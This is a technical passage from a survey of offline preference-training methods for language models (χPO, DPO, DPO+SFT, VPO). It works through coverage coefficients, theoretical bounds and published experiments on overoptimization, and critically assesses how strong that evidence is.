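A single-policy guarantee is often stronger than a comparator's coefficient suggests, because it holds for every comparator. Suppose a comparator has ratios of about 5, except that one response in a thousand has a ratio of a million. Its coefficient is about 1,000. The guarantee also holds for a trimmed version that never gives those rare responses. The trimmed version has a coefficient of about 5, and its average reward is lower by at most a thousandth of the reward range.

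Chen and colleagues measured the coverage profile on a synthetic graph reasoning task, for which they knew the true data distribution. The KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. At the end of training, the KL divergence scaled linearly with sequence length, but the coverage profile did not. These results concern how well a model covers its own training distribution. Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody can compute either quantity when the data's true probabilities are unknown, as they usually are for public preference data.

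*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) estimates a different property, preference consistency, to decide which source of responses suits each stage of DPO training. No published work appears to report the coverage coefficient of a preference-trained language model relative to the pairs that trained it. The numbers worked out above are therefore illustrations, and where real policies fall between 8 and 17,000 is unknown.

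### The size of the other factors

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues, the guarantee for χPO, limits the shortfall to about

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the range of the true rewards and $V_{\max}$ the largest gap in implicit reward that any policy in the class assigns. The factor $e^{2R}$ has a simple reading. It is the square of the odds at which labellers prefer the best possible response to the worst. A range of 1 gives a factor of 7, but it also means that labellers pick the better of the two only 73% of the time. If they pick it 99% of the time, the range is 4.6 and the factor is 9,801. A range of 5 gives about 22,000.

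The table shows how many pairs are required for the bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of the reward range. The calculation assumes $V_{\max}=2R$, a hidden constant of 1, a $\beta$ tuned to the comparator, and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=10$, which corresponds to a class of only about 1,100 policies at $\delta=0.05$.

| Comparator | Range 1 | Range 3 | Range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy ($C=1$) | 220,000 | 650 million | 1.9 trillion |
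| Best-of-16 ($C=8.3$) | 1.8 million | 5.4 billion | 16 trillion |
| 5% per token over 200 tokens ($C\approx17{,}000$) | 3.8 billion | 11 trillion | 34 quadrillion |

UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts. With one pair per prompt and a reward range of 1, where no policy can be more than 1 worse than another, the bound allows the trained model to be 0.19 worse than the reference policy and 0.55 worse than best-of-16. With a range of 5, the bound is in the thousands and gives no useful guarantee. These figures also assume a policy class that is far too small. Counting every setting of a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters gives a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 78 billion. That count surely overstates how flexible training is in practice, but there is no accepted smaller number.

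The exponential factor is a worst case. Labellers choose the better response 99.3% of the time when its reward is higher by 5, and 99.8% of the time when it is higher by 6, so telling those two gaps apart takes many votes. The proof applies this worst case to every pair, including pairs with similar rewards, where votes are most informative.

The same constants appear in the prescribed penalty. To compete with all comparators at once without knowing their coverage, Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ in proportion to $V_{\max}e^{2R}\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$. With 60,000 pairs, this is 0.19 at a range of 1 and about 2,800 at a range of 5, a penalty so large that the policy would hardly move. Their experiments use 0.05 and 0.005. They also show that some $\beta$ achieves the bound's square-root dependence on coverage for every comparator at once, but it depends on unknown quantities, and they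 see no clear way to choose it from data.

This bound is too loose to show how many labels to buy, but it can still be used to compare algorithms. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound on the error, and adding badly covered policies to the class raises it only slightly. A lower bound supports the dependence on coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers algorithms given a reward model whose mean squared error on reference responses is $\varepsilon^2$. For any such algorithm and any $C^\star$ from 16 up to the largest coefficient possible, it constructs a case with a comparator whose coefficient is at most $C^\star$, in which the algorithm falls short by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^\star\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is at least 0.01 for a coefficient of 16 and at least 0.33 for one of 17,000. The result concerns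 choosing responses at the time of use, with no further training, but offline training faces the same obstacle.

### Pairs from other models

All these coefficients compare a policy with the reference policy, and χPO's theory assumes that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair. Mixed datasets such as UltraFeedback violate this assumption. The summarization experiment of Huang and colleagues also violates it, because its dataset dates from 2020 and its reference policy is built on Pythia, a model family from 2023.

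The mismatch matters because χPO measures uncertainty by distance from the reference policy. Suppose responses of kind A make up 30% of the dataset, because a stronger model in the pool often writes them, but the reference policy gives them only 0.1% probability. Responses of kind B never appear in the dataset, and the reference policy gives them 10%. Moving half of the policy's probability to A gives a coefficient of 250, and moving half to B gives 2.8. With $\beta=0.05$, the chi-squared penalty subtracts 6.2 units of reward for A, which thousands of comparisons may support, and 0.04 for B, which has no data.

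If the reference policy is one of the models in the pool, the theoretical guarantee weakens but still holds. Suppose ten models contribute equally and each response in a pair comes from a model picked independently at random. Then one pair in a hundred has two reference responses, so the squared error on reference pairs is at most 100 times the error on the dataset, and the shortfall bound grows at most tenfold. This argument doesn't apply when a developer fine-tunes a new model and downloads a public dataset, because the model didn't exist when others collected the responses. Rafailov and colleagues suggested in 2023 that when the model behind the data is unavailable, developers should first fine-tune on the chosen responses, which moves the reference policy closer to the data without making the two equal.

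Newer theory mostly keeps the assumption. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) assumes independent, identically distributed responses, and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) draws both responses from the reference policy. The ensemble method of Barla and colleagues is an exception.

The theory of Liu and colleagues also allows mixed datasets, and its coefficient can be much smaller because it counts only errors that some reward function in the class could make. Suppose the only unknown part of the reward is a weight on length, responses in the data vary in length with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the comparator writes 50 tokens more than the baseline on average. The coefficient is then $50/(50\sqrt2)=0.71$, whatever the weight. It stays at 0.71 even if the comparator also changes its phrasing enough to have a density-ratio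 coefficient of 17,000, because every function in the class rewards phrasing correctly.

Similarly, *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a generalized coefficient that can be finite even when some density ratio is infinite, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* measures coverage over features of responses. Whether coverage is realistic for language models then depends on how their reward estimates generalize from one response to another, which we can't determine by inspecting the dataset. A narrow class of reward functions makes coverage easy but may exclude the true reward. In the example, if labellers did care about phrasing, the coefficient would still be small, but the theorem would no longer apply.

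χPO does not benefit from this refinement. Huang and colleagues say that such tighter coefficients appear to be out of reach for their techniques. A developer can therefore choose between a theorem with the tighter coefficient, which needs a convex reward class before it covers the loss that people train, and a theorem for general classes with the cruder coefficient.

### Prompts from another source

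Users also send prompts that differ from those in the dataset. Liu and colleagues' extension to new prompts requires the ratio of new to old prompt frequencies to be bounded. To check this for two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, they converted each prompt to a vector of 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model and plotted all the prompts along the two directions in which the training prompts vary most. They conclude from the plots that the condition approximately holds.

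The plots cannot establish coverage, though they could have revealed a problem, for example if the benchmark prompts had formed a separate cluster. Projecting data onto two axes can lower the largest ratio between two distributions but cannot raise it. The axes also show how the training prompts differ from one another, which may not be how the benchmark prompts differ from them.

A plot of two axes can miss a large difference between two sets of prompts. Suppose the embeddings of both sets are normally distributed with independent coordinates, and the sets have the same mean on the two plotted axes but differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of the other 1,534. The two sets would look identical in the plot, but a simple classifier that used all the coordinates could tell which set a prompt came from 97.5% of the time. The average density ratio over the new prompts would be 4.6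 million, and the largest ratio would be infinite. Training such a classifier on the real prompts would be a more informative test than the plots, though it would not measure the coverage of the responses.

### Realizability and exact optimization

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the policy class contains the exact optimum of the objective with the mixed chi-squared and KL penalty, and its bound has no term for a class that only comes close. A language model produces that optimum one token at a time, which is demanding. Let $\rho^\star$ be the optimal density ratio of a complete response. The probability of the next token $y_h$ after the text so far, $s$, must be

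$$\pi^\star(y_h\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s)\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho^\star\mid s,y_h]}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho^\star\mid s]}.$$

The network has to predict, at every token, the average ratio over all possible continuations. Suppose a mathematics problem has two equally likely first steps, and the reference policy goes on to solve it 36% of the time after one and 4% after the other. The comparator that gives only correct solutions has a coefficient of 5, so the data cover it well. But it takes the first route 90% of the time, so a model can represent it only if the model can tell which route is more likely to succeed before writing the solution. Good coverage therefore does not make this comparator easy to realize. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* describes its realizability assumption as standard in learning theory but "certainly non-trivial".

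The theorem also assumes exact optimization, which the objective itself makes harder. χPO clips the gap in implicit reward to the interval $[-2R, 2R]$, and the gradient for a pair is zero outside it. If updates for other pairs push a pair's gap far enough in the wrong direction, that pair no longer contributes a gradient to correct it.

Good coverage at the start does not guarantee easy optimization, even with a known reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with one prompt and a base model that gives the optimal answer at least a sixth of the time. They analyze exact gradient ascent on the expected reward, with a KL penalty of any weight and a policy that has a separate score for every response. Before the policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the probability of the optimal answer falls to about $e^{-c/\sqrt\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$, while the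 average reward keeps rising. Training then stalls for a very long time. They show that resetting the KL reference to the latest policy mitigates the collapse.

This result shows that a policy can lose a good response that the base model often gave, even when the reward has no errors. It comes from online training with a reward that the learner can query, so it does not show that χPO or DPO fails in the same way. In offline training, resetting the reference would have another drawback, because the data would still come from the old source and each reset would move the policy further from that data.

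### Preferences without a single reward

Groups of people can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if each person is consistent. For example, three labellers might rank three responses as a, b, c; as b, c, a; and as c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. If a dataset has many comparisons of a with b and of b with c but none of a with c, the fitted reward falls by 0.69 from a to b and by another 0.69 from b to c. The model then predicts that a beats c 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. More votes on the two pairs in the dataset would not correct this error.

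Without a reward, "best" needs another definition. Huang and colleagues use the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. They write $\ell^\star(\pi,\pi')$ for twice the probability that labellers prefer $\pi$ to $\pi'$, minus one, and measure a learned policy by its duality gap,

$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi)=\max_{\pi}\ell^\star(\pi,\hat\pi)-\min_{\pi}\ell^\star(\hat\pi,\pi).$$

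Since $\ell^\star(\pi,\pi')=-\ell^\star(\pi',\pi)$, the gap is twice the strongest opponent's edge over $\hat\pi$, and a minimax winner over all policies has a gap of zero.

Their Theorem 7.1 states that no single-policy guarantee is possible in this setting. It uses two problems that have the same reference policy and differ only in the labellers' preferences. In both, some minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2. Even if the learner knows that the true preferences are one of these two candidates, any algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of the problems, however many comparisons it sees.

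A small example, different from the one in the theorem, shows how this can happen. The reference policy gives responses a and b equally often and never gives c. Labellers are evenly split between a and b.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a against c | a wins 70% | c always wins |
| b against c | c always wins | b wins 70% |
| Minimax winner | a | b |

The policies that always answer a and always answer b each have a density ratio of 2. The dataset contains only comparisons of a with b, which have the same results in both worlds. A learner that picks a does well in World 1 but always loses to c in World 2. The best hedge answers a and b 29% of the time each and c 43% of the time, and even then some response beats the learner 59% of the time in either world. The Bradley-Terry model rules out both worlds, because if a and b tie, they have the same reward and must do equally well against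 c. Under that model, the data only need to cover a good response, but with general preferences they must also cover the responses that could beat it.

Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of χPO for this setting. The algorithm first fits a preference model $\hat\ell$ to the labelled pairs by least squares, then improves the policy over $T$ rounds of self-play. In each round, the reward of a response is its predicted preference over a sample from the current policy. The next policy comes from a regression on unlabelled pairs of reference responses, with the mixed chi-squared and KL penalty and a second penalty for moving away from the current policy. The output is an even mixture of all the policies.

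With $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled pairs, and leaving out logarithmic factors, Theorem 7.2 bounds the duality gap of this mixture by

$$\min_{C\ge1}\left\{\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi,C)+C\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\right\}.$$

The first term is the advantage that the strongest opponent of $\hat\pi$ has over the strongest opponent whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most $C$ on every prompt. The guarantee is useful if the data cover some opponent that is nearly as strong as the strongest one. They don't in the example with two worlds. In both worlds, response c beats an even mixture of a and b 65% of the time, so the first term is 0.3 for every value of $C$.

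This is a weaker requirement than covering every policy, which would make the first term zero, but a developer can't check it before training because it depends on the policy that training produces. The algorithm also needs a stronger form of realizability, in which the class must contain the exact solution of every round for any preference model and any current policy. The theorem sets $T=mn/(nV_{\max}^2+m)$, which gives 12,000 rounds for 60,000 pairs of each kind and $V_{\max}=2$, the smallest value the theorem allows. Each round requires fitting a new language model.

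## Do these objectives degrade less than DPO in experiments?

χPO has the most direct evidence. In a summarization study by its inventors, it lost less quality than DPO as training went on, although the best DPO run was about as good as the best χPO run. The tests of DPO+SFT mostly compare finished models, and VPO's inventors tested it offline on only one language task, multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.

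A final score can't show whether quality fell from an earlier peak. A flat curve doesn't show that a method is better, since conservative DPO had a flatter curve than plain DPO on the movie-review task with flipped labels but ended lower. Any objective can also avoid a fall by keeping the model close to the reference policy, as a larger $\beta$ does in plain DPO. A convincing test would measure quality throughout training, compare the methods at their best settings and record how far each model moved from the reference policy.

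### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, a dataset with about 93,000 training pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained for one, two or four passes through the data (epochs), with three random seeds per setting, and used the same learning rate and batch size for both methods. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the summaries in the supervised fine-tuning data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, with standard errors over the seeds. The standard errors in the last column assume that the runs are independent.

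| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 0.7 ± 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 10.0 ± 1.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 35.9 ± 4.2 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 49.4 ± 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.1 ± 0.8 |

DPO and χPO tie at $\beta=0.05$ after one epoch, which is the best setting for both and which Huang and colleagues regard as a standard DPO setup. With more training, DPO falls by 17.8 points and χPO by 8.5. At $\beta=0.005$, DPO collapses, while χPO stays slightly above half at every length of training.

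A developer who tunes DPO well gains little from switching to χPO on this task, but χPO degrades performance much less than DPO when training runs too long or $\beta$ is too small. Huang and colleagues call χPO robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, but the two values they report differ by only one order of magnitude.

Each row of the table comes from separate runs with their own learning-rate schedules. Huang and colleagues also recorded win rates every 250 steps during two-epoch runs. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, with large differences between seeds, and then fell. χPO's kept improving and levelled off during the second epoch. This is what one would expect from an objective that resists overoptimization, though the result comes from one small model and one dataset.

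The experiment differs from the χPO theorem in two ways. The theorem concerns the average reward of responses sampled from the policy, but GPT-4o judged summaries generated by always taking the most likely next token. A model that sometimes gives very bad answers when sampled can still do well on that test. The theorem also guarantees that training won't leave the model much worse than the reference policy, but the results table omits the reference model's win rate, which is needed to check this.

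### The loss behind these numbers

χPO has the same derivation as DPO but starts from a stronger penalty. Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Write $\rho$ for the density ratio and let $\mu(x)$ be the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big(\rho+\log\rho\big)+\mu(x).$$

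As in DPO, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference between two responses. The result is the DPO loss with $\rho+\log\rho$ in place of $\log\rho$, apart from the clipping of large reward gaps. The KL term is included because the optimum under the chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation fails for them.

The extra $\rho$ matters most for responses that become more likely. At $\beta=0.05$, raising a response's implicit reward by 0.5 requires multiplying its probability by 22,000 under DPO, but only by 9 under χPO. Lowering it by 0.5 requires dividing the probability by 22,000 under DPO and by 8,000 under χPO. The loss on a pair depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so χPO can fit the labels with far smaller increases in response probabilities.

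It also changes the direction of each training step. With $w$ as the DPO weight on a pair, gradient descent on χPO moves the parameters along

$$\beta w\Big[(1+\rho_w)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-(1+\rho_l)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big],$$

where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the density ratios of the chosen and the rejected response. At the start both ratios are 1, and the step is the same as DPO's with $\beta$ doubled outside the sigmoid. Suppose the chosen response then becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one loses nearly all its probability. χPO now pushes the chosen response up 11 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, whereas DPO always pushes equally hard on both. A likelihood term on the chosen responses tilts the step the same way, but there the tilt does not depend on how far the response has already moved.

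Density ratios over whole summaries can be enormous, and Huang and colleagues found that they sometimes made training unstable. In the experiments they therefore replaced $\rho+\log\rho$ with

$$\rho^{a}+\gamma\log\rho,$$

and searched over $a=1/4$ or $1$ and $\gamma=0.1$ or $1$. With $a=\gamma=1$ this is χPO. With $a=1/4$, the penalty lies between the KL and the chi-squared divergence in strength. They say that it also has a single-policy guarantee, with a slower rate.

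Their list of final settings gives the exponent parameter as 1.25 or 2.00. These values match the search if they stand for $1+a$, the order of the corresponding divergence. If so, only the two-epoch runs at $\beta=0.05$ used the chi-squared penalty. The table below shows how much the settings differ. The "initial strength" is the change in implicit reward for a small change in log-probability near the reference policy, relative to DPO at the same $\beta$. The last two columns show how many times more likely a very rare response must become for its implicit reward to rise by 1.

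| Runs | a | γ | Initial strength | Increase under the modified χPO | Increase under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, 1 epoch | 1/4 | 1 | 1.25 | 16,000 | 485 million |
| β = 0.05, 2 epochs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 485 million |
| β = 0.05, 4 epochs | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 150,000 | 485 million |
| β = 0.005, all lengths | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.6 billion | $7\times10^{86}$ |

With $\gamma=0.1$, the modified objective constrains small changes less than DPO does, and constrains changes more than DPO only once a response is about 170 times as likely as under the reference policy. It also allows far larger increases than the chi-squared penalty does. The experiments therefore support a family of penalties stronger than KL, and only one row tests the objective in the theorem.

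χPO's drop from 56.5% to 48.0% at $\beta=0.05$ compares two different objectives, because the settings changed between one epoch and four. If Huang and colleagues chose each setting by its win rate, then the one-epoch setting would have scored no better than 48.0% after four epochs, apart from noise. Choosing the best of four equally good settings by noisy win rates would also add about one standard error, or one to two points, to χPO's figures, while DPO had no extra parameters to tune. This can't account for gaps of 6 points or more, but it is larger than χPO's lead of 0.7 points after one epoch.

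### A better objective or a tighter constraint?

At the same $\beta$, the χPO policy had a much lower KL divergence from the reference policy than the DPO policy did. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a better balance between bias and variance. A larger $\beta$ would also have kept DPO closer to the reference policy, and the largest value in their comparison is 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarization when they introduced DPO in 2023.

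The choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal in an actual training run, mainly because it determines when training stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart. A small $\beta$ does not simply make the steps smaller, because both methods used AdamW, which rescales the gradient by its recent size. DPO's weight on a pair depends on $\beta$ times the gap between the two log density ratios. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls as the gap grows, as the table shows.

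| Gap in log density ratio | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.05 | Weight at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 100 nats | nearly 0 | 0.007 | 0.38 |

At $\beta=0.5$, the loss has almost stopped widening the gap for a pair once it reaches 10 nats. At $\beta=0.005$, the loss still pushes at three quarters of its initial strength when the gap is 100 nats. A win rate of 0.5% may therefore mean that constant pushing has broken down the model's text, which can happen without any subtle error in the reward. The slower decline at $\beta=0.05$ looks more like the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF.

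Separating the two explanations would require DPO runs at several larger values of $\beta$, with win rate and KL divergence recorded at many checkpoints. If χPO is a better objective, it should win more often than DPO at the same KL divergence. The earlier example shows how this could happen, since the chi-squared penalty allowed a well-supported improvement while holding down an overrated rare response. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence for DPO and two related objectives in 2024, but the published table for χPO only compares runs at equal $\beta$.

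Such a test would need more judgements than the original one. If two models with win rates near 50% are each judged on 512 posts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of posts alone. Detecting a 2-point difference at two standard errors would take about 5,000 posts per model, as well as several seeds.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure because it does not determine the coverage coefficient. A χPO model that performed only as well as DPO at equal KL might still rely less on rare, poorly supported responses. Showing this would require judging sampled responses and examining the worst ones.

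### Does the likelihood of chosen responses measure overoptimization?

Liu and colleagues (2024) measured a different quantity, the log-probability that a model gives the chosen responses during training. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, each with DPO alone and with DPO plus a likelihood term. The log-probability fell continually under DPO and stayed notably higher with the likelihood term. They regard the fall as a consequence of overoptimization, because a model that shifts probability toward overrated responses has to take it away from others, including good ones in the data. On that view, the higher log-probability shows that the extra term works.

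The extra term is the log-probability of the chosen responses. Adding it to the objective should raise that log-probability whether or not the model's answers improve, so the plot mainly shows that the optimization worked. A model trained only to copy the chosen responses would score even higher on this measure.

In their own comparisons, answer quality improved while the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, which is a supposed symptom of overoptimization. DPO lowers the log-probability of these responses from the start, so the reference model gives them a higher probability than the DPO model does. Yet GPT-4 ranked the DPO model above the reference model in 77.3% of comparisons in one series and 67.3% in the other.

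A fall in the probability of the dataset's responses can also reflect real harm. Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses in which training settles on the wrong reward function and DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.05$, DPO lowers the probability of the safe response $a_0$ from 50% to 31%, because the policy moves most of its probability to the worthless $a_2$. χPO raises $a_0$ to 99.9% while using the same wrong reward. But Asadi and colleagues show that the fall can also be harmless, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to stop training.

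The strength of the likelihood term in these experiments depends on how its weight of 0.005 enters the loss. If the weight is the $\eta$ of the derivation, the term adds about 1% to the initial gradient on the chosen response's log-likelihood, and this share grows slowly in the series with $\beta=0.01$. If the weight multiplies the log-likelihood directly, without $\beta$, the term doubles that initial gradient in the same series and adds 20% in the series with $\beta=0.05$. A clearly visible difference between the likelihood curves is easier to explain with the direct weight, but the curves alone don't establish which form was used.

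### DPO+SFT against DPO in judged comparisons

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the finished models from two series of experiments. The "beta" series started from a supervised version of Mistral 7B and trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The "gemma" series started from a supervised version of Gemma 7B and trained for two epochs on about 7,000 pairs from several public datasets. Both follow the setups of the Zephyr models, two released chat models trained with DPO. They trained each method once per series.

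In the first test, GPT-4 compared answers to 200 held-out prompts, of which 150 remained after unusable verdicts were removed. The evaluation also included direct comparisons on two public benchmarks. The table gives the share of comparisons in which DPO+SFT beat DPO, counting ties as half a win.

| Series | Test prompts | Comparisons | DPO+SFT's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | Held-out UltraFeedback prompts | 150 | 56.0% | 4.1 |
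| Beta | MT-Bench | 160 | 57.8% | 3.9 |
| Gemma | Held-out prompts from its own data | 150 | 54.0% | 4.1 |
| Gemma | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 52.0% | 1.8 |

All four figures favour DPO+SFT, but none differs from 50% by more than two standard errors. Pooling the two tests in each series gives 57% for beta, about 2.4 standard errors above 50%, and 52% for gemma, about 1.4 standard errors above. So the beta model with the likelihood term is probably better than the one DPO model it was compared with. Each model was trained only once, so part of that difference could come from the random seed.

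In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports the percentage of answers that a judge prefers to those of a GPT-4 model, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | MT-Bench, beta | AlpacaEval 2.0, beta | MT-Bench, gemma | AlpacaEval 2.0, gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5.09 | 7.19 | 7.27 | 8.35 |
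| DPO, official release | 7.20 | 13.20 | 7.72 | 14.78 |
| DPO, trained by Liu and colleagues | 7.28 | 21.15 | 7.69 | 15.36 |
| DPO+SFT | 7.38 | 23.28 | 7.92 | 15.51 |

The AlpacaEval columns use the length-controlled version, on which the likelihood term adds 2.1 points in the beta series and 0.15 in the gemma series. The two DPO models in the beta series differ by 8 points, although both follow essentially the same recipe. On the uncorrected version, DPO+SFT leads by 3.7 points in the beta series, so length explains part of that gain.

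Two groups also got different scores for the same supervised Mistral model. Cen, Mei and colleagues, who introduced VPO, report 5.30 on MT-Bench and 8.01 on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the table lists 5.09 and 7.19. The MT-Bench difference of 0.21 is about twice the 0.10 gain from the likelihood term in the beta series. Comparisons within the table are more reliable than comparisons across papers because models in one study share a judge and a procedure, but a difference of 0.10 from one run is still weak evidence.

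In another test on Gemma models, Liu and colleagues divided the log-likelihood of each chosen response by its length and weighted this term by 0.2, with $\beta=0.5$. They report that this version matched or beat DPO on school mathematics, science questions and short programming tasks.

None of these tests measures degradation. Liu and colleagues tracked the likelihood of the chosen responses during training, but they judged answer quality only at the end. A small final advantage could mean that the likelihood term prevented a late decline, or equally that imitating good answers from stronger models helps from the first step.

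### VPO on multiple-choice questions

Cen, Mei and colleagues did track quality during training when they tested VPO. They used Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Google's Flan-T5-XL on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They prompted the models to answer with a single letter. For each training question, they made three preference pairs, each preferring the correct letter to one of the wrong ones.

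One experiment compared DPO, IPO and VPO over 3,000 training steps, measuring accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps, after tuning each method on validation data. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after 1,000 steps and got worse with longer training. VPO's accuracy held steady, and its advantage was clearer for the larger models.

One-letter answers make this an unusual test of overoptimization, because every listed option appears in the comparisons for each training question, so none of them is a rare, overrated response. The model can still overfit by memorizing the training questions. It can also move probability from the letters to other text, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the letters' probabilities. If a model starts with 40% on the correct letter and 20% on each wrong one, it can bring the DPO loss near zero by putting 1% on the correct letter, almost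 nothing on the wrong ones and 99% on some other text.

VPO's likelihood term, which in this test was ordinary supervised training on the correct answers, prevents this failure. But the baselines did not include a model trained only on those answers. If such a model kept its accuracy as well as VPO did, the preference loss would have contributed nothing to the result.

They also tested the pessimistic version on two artificial problems with known true rewards. One has ten responses with random rewards between 0 and 1. The other has 50 responses, and the reward depends on ten features. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO came closer to the best policy than a learner with no penalty at every dataset size plotted. The plots vary the amount of data rather than following a single model through training.

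The ten-response problem is also a mild test, because the reference policy covers every response well. It assigns each one a probability of at least 3.9%, so even a policy that always picks the least likely response has a coverage coefficient no higher than 25. The KL penalty at $\beta=1$ also limits every density ratio to 2.7. VPO's gain there comes from damping noisy estimates.

Their other language experiments collected new labels during training and gave the likelihood term the opposite, optimistic sign, so they do not test pessimism. One used the same summarization task as the χPO study, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and a larger one as the judge. Win rates against the supervised model trended upward over 5,000 steps for all the methods, including online DPO, but fluctuated more for the optimistic versions. The new labels may have been enough to prevent a decline with or without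 the optimistic term.

The other online experiment trained a Mistral model for three further rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. After the last round, VPO scored 22.15 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 and DPO scored 22.19. On MT-Bench, VPO scored 7.61 and DPO 7.46. Differences this small mean little, because the DPO scores come from another group's paper and the VPO scores come from the better of two checkpoints trained with different labelling procedures.

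### Comparisons by other groups

The results above come from the people who proposed each method. Rashidinejad and Tian had an interest in showing that their own method, POWER, worked well, but not in whether χPO or DPO+SFT beat DPO. Across their four Arena-Hard tests, DPO's average win rate was 22.8%, compared with 21.1% for χPO and 20.9% for DPO+SFT.

Each method beat DPO in only one of the four tests, χPO by 6.2 points and DPO+SFT by 0.6. These scores are from finished models, so a method could have declined less than DPO and still ended lower because it had improved less before declining. But the results do show that the advantages reported in the original papers don't automatically carry over to other models and data.

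χPO seems to do better against DPO when the initial model writes the responses, as χPO's theorem assumes. In that case it led DPO by about 1 point on average, but it trailed by almost 5 points when the datasets supplied the responses. Two datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and χPO also did well on summaries that other models had written.

The likelihood term also did not improve on reward distillation in the biased summarization tests of Fisch and colleagues. Those runs were long enough to show a decline, but Fisch and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for each method, and a well-chosen $\beta$ already removes much of the damage that pessimism is meant to prevent.
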